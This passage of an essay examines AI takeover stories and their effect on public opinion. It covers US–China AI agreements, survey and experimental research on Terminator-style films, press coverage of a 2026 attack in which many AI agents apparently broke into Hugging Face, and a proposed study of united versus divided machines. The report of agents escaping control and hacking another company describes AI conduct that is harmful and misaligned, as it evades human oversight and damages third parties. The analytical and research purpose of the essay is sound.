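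The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the plan on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says the two countries expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wants to prevent misunderstandings between them but has "no illusions" about their differences. Such a channel could be useful even between enemies. For example, if an AI system attacked a power grid by accident, a quick, believable warning might stop the other government from treating it as an act of war.

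Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. An official's description of a conversation is weaker than a treaty with inspections, and "major" can be interpreted in many ways.

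Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries opposed the rules, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The United States was thus using enforceable rules to compete, while cooperation on AI risk rested on promises. Analysts quoted in Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* thought Trump had gained little of substance from his three meetings with Xi that year. The two planned to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

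Cooperation during these months was partial. Competing companies accepted the same list of safeguards and hostile governments agreed to warn each other, but neither agreement slowed anyone down. Even so, this is more cooperation than people manage in most takeover stories before the fighting starts.

It is less clear that an incident started the cooperation. The July attack seems to have influenced the wording of the accord, and it gave people an example to argue about. But in June Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, apparently because of concern about hacking. The attack may have sped up cooperation that was already happening.

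### Disagreement about whether there is a threat

Nobody in *Independence Day* can doubt that the aliens exist. The survivors in *The Terminator* unite after a nuclear war, when nobody could still argue that Skynet is harmless. In 2026, people were still arguing about whether AI could take over and, if so, how soon. Even those who had studied the Hugging Face attack disagreed about how serious a warning it was.

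This disagreement is enough to divide people who want the same things and trust each other completely. Suppose two leaders agree that a takeover would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's delay. One thinks the delay would reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, so she expects it to prevent ten times as much harm as it causes. The other thinks it would reduce the chance by only a hundredth of a point, so he expects it to prevent a tenth as much harm as it causes. He will vote against the delay even though he is neither greedy nor a traitor, which are the usual explanations in films.

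A third leader might share the first one's fears and still refuse to stop because she expects a competitor to continue. Better evidence about the danger could change the second leader's mind, but the third would also need a way to check what her competitor was doing. Outside audits could help with both problems if rivals could see and compare the results, which the accord does not require.

People may also agree that there is a threat but disagree about what it is. Someone who mainly fears that China will get the most powerful AI first sees slowing AI development as helping the enemy. This problem doesn't arise in the robot experiments, because their robots belong to no country. Real AI systems have owners, so fear of another country's AI could just as easily make people more hostile to each other as unite them.

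### Human division when the machines are divided too

A takeover story may be right that people would be divided even if it is wrong that the machines would act as one. The first claim is much easier to believe, because governments and companies regularly fail to agree in public, whereas there is no known incident of AIs from rival companies joining forces against people.

Human rivalry is also one of the main reasons to expect AIs to be divided. If the United States and China trusted each other enough to build one system together, as they do at the end of the race in *AI 2027*, there would be fewer independent AIs to expose a plot. People who want protection from a takeover therefore need enough unity to agree on safety rules and report incidents, but not so much that they put everything under one AI.

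If people don't cooperate, even AIs that never side with each other could do a great deal of harm. A flaw in one company's training methods may well exist in its competitors' too, but a company that fears lawsuits or lost customers has a reason to keep quiet about it. The others may then discover the flaw only through their own accidents. A government that depends on an AI to defend it against a rival will hesitate to switch it off, even if it suspects something is wrong. The rival government may be hesitating for the same reason, even though the two AIs have never communicated.

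## How takeover stories affect what the public expects

A government deciding whether to switch off an AI will depend on officials and voters who mostly know machine takeovers from fiction. Critics of stories in which the machines act as one say that this fiction misleads people. They are right only if people know the stories, the stories change what people believe, and the machines' unity contributes to that change. Surveys cover the first point fairly well, experiments on the second have had mixed results, and hardly anyone has studied the third.

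### How many people know the films

In February 2016, interviewers for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) phoned 1,021 American adults and asked them to choose the best film about AI from a list. *I, Robot* got 27% and *The Terminator* 18%, so 45% chose a film in which one mind commands the hostile machines. About one in five had seen none of the films; *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives that figure as 19%.

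This is a rough measure, since people can name a film they know only by reputation. A newer poll shows how much familiarity varies between films. For Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304029* (2023), 2,201 American adults gave their opinions of 25 films about AI in April 2023. Sixty percent had no opinion of *M3GAN*, a recent film about a murderous robot doll, and 53% had none of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001). Among people aged 65 and over, 84% had no opinion of *M3GAN*, compared with 38% of those under 35. But neither film is a takeover story, and people who don't know either one may still know what Skynet is.

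Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much people learn from films.

People who know a film don't necessarily think of it when they think about AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Many more people, 554, mentioned robots, and 56 mentioned the end of the world or AI taking over. The interviews took place in March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, so the answers might be quite different now.

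### What people say they fear

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's 2019 British survey asked people about the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents saw more benefit than worry in only two of the eight ideas, one of which was that AI could make life easier. A quarter of respondents associated AI mainly with robots. Many felt powerless over its development, which they thought companies and governments controlled. Because the fear of "uprising" was one broad category, the answers don't show how many machines people had in mind.

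The same ambiguity affects newer research. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rate 15 of 71 short scenarios for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. One scenario reads "AI considers humans as a threat". A person who thinks this likely could be imagining one machine, an alliance, or several systems that reached the same view separately.

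Other risks from AI worry people more than takeover does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about threats to human existence. An American survey that Brauner and colleagues cite likewise found more worry about concrete problems such as losing jobs.

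Some people picture AI as a sentient, autonomous being. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested short definitions of AI. Afterwards, 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious and understand better that it detects patterns. A few sentences can therefore weaken one part of the Skynet picture, at least for a short time. But a person who learns that AI isn't conscious may still expect all AI systems to act together.

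### Why viewing habits do not settle the matter

UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Delaware news article, reports that in the 2020 survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more to be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. One might expect the reverse if films made people afraid of AI.

That doesn't show that the films reassured anyone, because people who already like technology may be more inclined to watch science fiction. Men and people with more education were also more favourable to AI, and if they watched more science fiction, the gap would appear even if films had no effect. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted for such differences, and for how often people followed and discussed technology, watching science fiction no longer had a statistically significant link with support for AI.

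They interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. This is a better test, because a lasting enthusiasm for technology should already have affected someone's first answers. Science fiction viewing on its own did not predict whether people became more or less favourable to AI.

Its apparent effect did depend on what else people did. Brewer and colleagues measured support on a five-point scale and viewing in four steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. If V is viewing, N is following technology news and T is talking about technology, each scored from 0 to 3, their model estimates the part of later support that involves viewing as

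V × (0.02 + 0.06N − 0.09T).

Each extra step of viewing was associated with about 0.20 more support for someone who followed the news nearly every day but rarely talked about technology, and with 0.25 less for someone who talked about it nearly every day but rarely followed the news. These are extreme combinations, and the researchers did not assign anyone to watch, read or talk. But the result is consistent with the idea that people interpret a film partly through what they read and hear elsewhere.

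In 2020, people were more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control (13%) than as a source of progress (9%), although news coverage had emphasised progress more often. Frequent science fiction viewers were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous, which weakens the case that films explain the difference. But comparing frequent viewers with occasional ones would not reveal the Skynet story's influence if nearly everyone has absorbed it from jokes, headlines and trailers.

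Comparisons between countries have similar problems. In *My Boss the Computer*, Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021) write that fiction has greatly influenced how the public sees AI, and contrast *The Terminator* with friendlier Japanese characters such as Astro Boy. They then cite a study of nearly 500 people in which Americans were the most positive about robots and Japanese participants were more negative. Even if Americans had been the more negative group, that would have proved little about the influence of fiction, because the United States and Japan differ in much more than their films.

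### Experiments with labels, pictures and headlines

An experiment avoids these problems by randomly assigning what people see. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did this in a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, which they describe in Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to frighten the public.

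Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether people objected more to autonomous weapons when the question called them "killer robots". They also tested whether a reminder of science fiction changed people's answers. They asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, then asked about the weapons, and reversed the order for the other half. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

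People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and being reminded of it strengthened their opposition. This is some evidence that films can affect opinion, but only among the most devoted viewers. Because the questions were asked in random order, the survey can show how the reminder affected these viewers, but not whether years of watching had made them more opposed to begin with. Carpenter had reported in an earlier post that using the campaign's "killer robots" name did not change support for a ban either, and concluded that people fear the weapons themselves.

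*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of pictures. The data came from the first wave of the 2020 survey, in which all 1,936 participants read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and some read neither. Participants saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly household robots or film villains, or no picture. The villains were Skynet, shown as its logo and a Terminator, and Ultron from the Avengers films.

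People who read only the optimistic statement were slightly more favourable to AI than people who read only the pessimistic one (d = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but seemed to matter when combined with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support ranged from 2.22 among people who saw the villains and read about the end of humanity to 2.70 among those who saw voice assistants and read about progress.

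That gap can't be attributed to the Terminator picture alone, because the two groups also read different statements. They were also the highest and lowest of the sixteen groups, so chance probably exaggerates the difference. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who weren't sure what a picture implied about AI used the text to interpret it. This would also help explain why following the news changed the apparent effect of watching science fiction in the later study.

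Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Across three online experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

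Young and Carpenter planned their study long before the current debate about takeover. None of these experiments showed participants a film. They used a label, a logo or a headline, which takes a few seconds to read, and most participants had probably known about killer robots for years. The weak results show that one more reminder changes little, but the experiments did not measure the effect of decades of films.

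Longer or more personal treatments can have larger effects. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to a common assumption, the stories did not lower people's trust in politics. Fiction can therefore affect political attitudes in ways that are hard to predict from its plot.

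*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI created simulations of two long-term risks, personalised for each participant. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, the simulations made the risks feel closer and raised support for satellite cybersecurity policies by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. One possible reason for the difference is that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. If so, a vivid takeover story would affect people most on questions they had never considered, probably including how many machines would be on each side. But the experiment was not about AI takeover, so this is only a reasonable guess.

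### "Skynet Day" in the news

The attack on Hugging Face gave journalists a real event to compare with the films. An Associated Press article republished by the American radio station WTOP describes "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July 2026, when news of the attack alarmed people around the world. According to the article, Skynet now looks like a forecast of how "a rogue artificial intelligence system" hacked into another company.

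The main idea the Associated Press takes from the films is a breakout. Besides Skynet and HAL, it mentions the alien queen that works out how to use a lift in *Aliens* and the dinosaurs that open a door in *Jurassic Park*. It then discusses weapons, quoting the American general Paul Selva's phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for machines that can kill before people have agreed on the rules. It also presents people as divided, as the usual story does, complaining that they can't agree on what guardrails AI needs.

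The article describes one model that escaped and broke into another company, which makes the comparison with Skynet easier. It never mentions that many agents took part in the attack. This omission may not have been deliberate, because the article appeared in July and METR published its count of the agents only in late August. The influence of films therefore can't fully explain it.

In NPR's *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, journalists Scott Detrow and Geoff Brumfiel discuss what they take from films about killer AI. Detrow learned from *The Terminator* that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. Brumfiel prefers *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die. Brumfiel is more interested in how unpredictable AI can be than in its hostility.

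Brumfiel does mention the 1,200 agents, but he says "they were all coordinating" to break into Hugging Face. This is a small slip in a radio conversation, but about 500 of the agents took no part in the attack, and his wording gives the whole group a single aim. He uses the incident to explain why *Ex Machina* frightens him, although the film's plot depends mostly on one robot's hidden intentions.

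The Associated Press says that Skynet "is not at hand", and Brumfiel doubts that the world is heading for the Terminator scenario yet. These two pieces show that journalists can use the same films to make different points, only some of which depend on the machines acting as one. Two examples can't represent the whole press, and neither shows what readers or listeners concluded.

### The harms that critics claim

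The most direct criticism is that people who expect one hostile mind will overlook gradual or scattered failures. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments about advanced AI are easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make the scenarios they describe the greatest risk. The Wire Science similarly contrasts Skynet with a catastrophe caused by a chain of accidents, which it names after Lemony Snicket, who wrote *A Series of Unfortunate Events*.

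Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about AI catastrophe remained just as worried about present harms, which is evidence against the broadest version of the charge that takeover stories distract people from other dangers. But their experiments compared catastrophe with harms such as bias. Stories about a dramatic takeover might still distract people from a slow one, such as the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone could take extinction by AI very seriously and still wait for an attack that never comes, while companies and governments gradually hand over decisions to AI.

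Critics also fear that policy will focus on the wrong dangers. In a 2016 CBS News poll, 68% thought it a good idea for all devices with AI to have an off button. That is sensible whether or not one believes in a Skynet-style takeover, but a button works best if people know which machine to stop and can manage without that machine. It would help less if hundreds of companies ran separate systems that each did a little harm, or if hospitals and power companies could no longer work without AI.

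A writer can reject Hollywood's picture and still reason about a single machine. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that extravagant scenarios obscure more immediate dangers such as cyberattacks and economic upheaval. It also argues that because AI depends on electricity, chips, cooling and networks, people could in most scenarios stop "the supposedly omnipotent machine" by interrupting one of them. This argument is fairly strong against one machine in a known building, but weaker against copies in many countries or AIs that people are afraid to switch off because their rivals won't do the same. The article itself speculates that copies of an AI might communicate as a "hive mind".

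Companies may benefit from this confusion. The Wire Science says it costs AI companies much less to draw attention to a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm their products already do. Live Science calls such warnings marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Some companies may well think this way, but that doesn't show whether their warnings are true. It is also unclear whether films are responsible, since companies could give the same warnings without them.

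The third charge, almost the reverse of the first, is that the films make real dangers look silly. People who warn about AI takeover have to explain that they don't mean Terminators, and opponents can dismiss the warning by mentioning one. The debate over autonomous weapons provides some evidence of this, since opponents of a ban said the public's fears came from popular culture. But when Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or practical reasons for objecting to machines that decide whom to kill.

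There is a similar argument about warnings of extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that defends taking such risks seriously, quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. But critics can call a risk speculative without thinking of a film, so it is hard to know how much scepticism the Terminator has caused.

Films could make some people too afraid of united machines and others too embarrassed to discuss them. These opposite effects might cancel out in a survey average, and researchers who measured only average fear would then conclude that the films had changed nothing.

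### The case for the films

Defenders of takeover stories say they give people a way to think about a danger that otherwise seems too abstract. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* draws this lesson from the Terminator's killer robots. A film can show what it would mean to lose control of a weapon, including consequences that a policy paper might barely mention. James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, said in a 2023 interview quoted by WTOP that he worried most about the use of AI as a weapon, because people would be unable to de-escalate.

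That danger doesn't depend on the machines being united, so a story can be wrong about the number of minds and still be useful. Two rival military AIs could escalate a war because they are enemies, and a viewer could learn to worry about this from *The Terminator* even though Skynet fights alone. Selva also used the film to discuss machines that make lethal decisions, and his conundrum is the same whether one machine makes those decisions or thousands do.

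Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and see no connection with their own lives. A film can supply that connection through a character such as Sarah Connor, who has a job and a flat before the war reaches her.

Films about killer machines have been popular for decades, but according to Trippenbach and colleagues, the public still hasn't mobilised. They find that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The films may make takeover thinkable without making viewers feel it could happen to them. *The As-If Machine* suggests that a story set in the viewer's own life would do better, though it tested risks other than takeover.

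Portraying the machines as a single enemy can also be defended as the kind of simplification teachers use. A viewer who has never thought about AI can follow such a story, and can learn later that real systems have many makers. But most viewers never learn this, and nobody has measured whether the stories lead them to expect real AI to act as a single mind.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compared united machines with divided ones, and no published study appears to have done so. Both film villains used by Bingaman and colleagues are single minds, but the pictures of them might have had the same effect if participants had believed that Terminators often fought each other.

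Other studies compare texts that differ in too many ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study in which AI experts each read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The study could show whether some texts are more persuasive than others, but it couldn't isolate the effect of any one feature of a story because the texts have different authors, subjects and styles.

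Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a more suitable approach, in which researchers simulate a future technology, change one feature of it, and measure how people respond to each version. Rahwan and colleagues accept that people may react differently to an imagined future than to a real one, and suggest that immersive methods could reduce this difference. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar comparison. Participants state their views before and after reading a packet of articles that either does or doesn't describe AI in human terms.

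To study machine unity, researchers could write two versions of one takeover story:

| Part of the story | United version | Divided version |
|---|---|---|
| The machines | AIs from five companies follow one plan | AIs from five companies follow separate plans and sabotage each other |
| The first sign of trouble | Power cuts in three countries | The same |
| The people | Governments argue about whether to switch the AIs off | The same |
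| The ending | People lose control of food and energy supplies | The same |

The ending is the hardest part to keep the same. In most stories, divided machines give people an ally or at least a warning, so the divided version would be more hopeful. Readers might then be less afraid because people survived, not because the machines disagreed. A story could avoid this by following the game setting *Reign of Steel*, in which the AIs quarrel and people still lose. Both versions would also need to be equally long and exciting, and the researchers should write several pairs of stories so that the result doesn't depend on one plot.

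A study of this effect would need to measure how people expect AI to go wrong, not how frightening they find it. Participants could divide 100 points between several ways of losing control, such as one runaway system, an alliance of rival systems, unrelated accidents and a gradual handover. They could read about failures at three companies in one week and say whether they suspected a plot, a shared fault or a coincidence. They could also divide a budget between off switches, outside audits and a system for reporting accidents. If critics are right, people who read the version in which the machines act as one should give more points to a single system or an alliance, suspect a plot more often, and spend less on detecting scattered failures.

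The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If machine unity had as small an effect as the difference between Bingaman and colleagues' optimistic and pessimistic statements (d = 0.17), each version would need about 540 readers, or 1,100 altogether.

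Researchers could add two versions in which the governments cooperate, to find out whether human division matters as well. United machines might alarm readers only when the people in the story are quarrelling. To detect a difference of the same size in the effect of machine unity between quarrelling and cooperating governments, the study would need about 4,300 readers, four times as many. It should also question them again a month later, because a story that changes someone's answers for only ten minutes is unlikely to affect how they vote.

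Participants would still bring their own ideas about AI to the story. Someone who has known about Skynet since childhood might read about five quarrelling AIs and remember a single enemy. The researchers should ask each reader how many sides there were among the machines, and treat wrong answers as a finding too.
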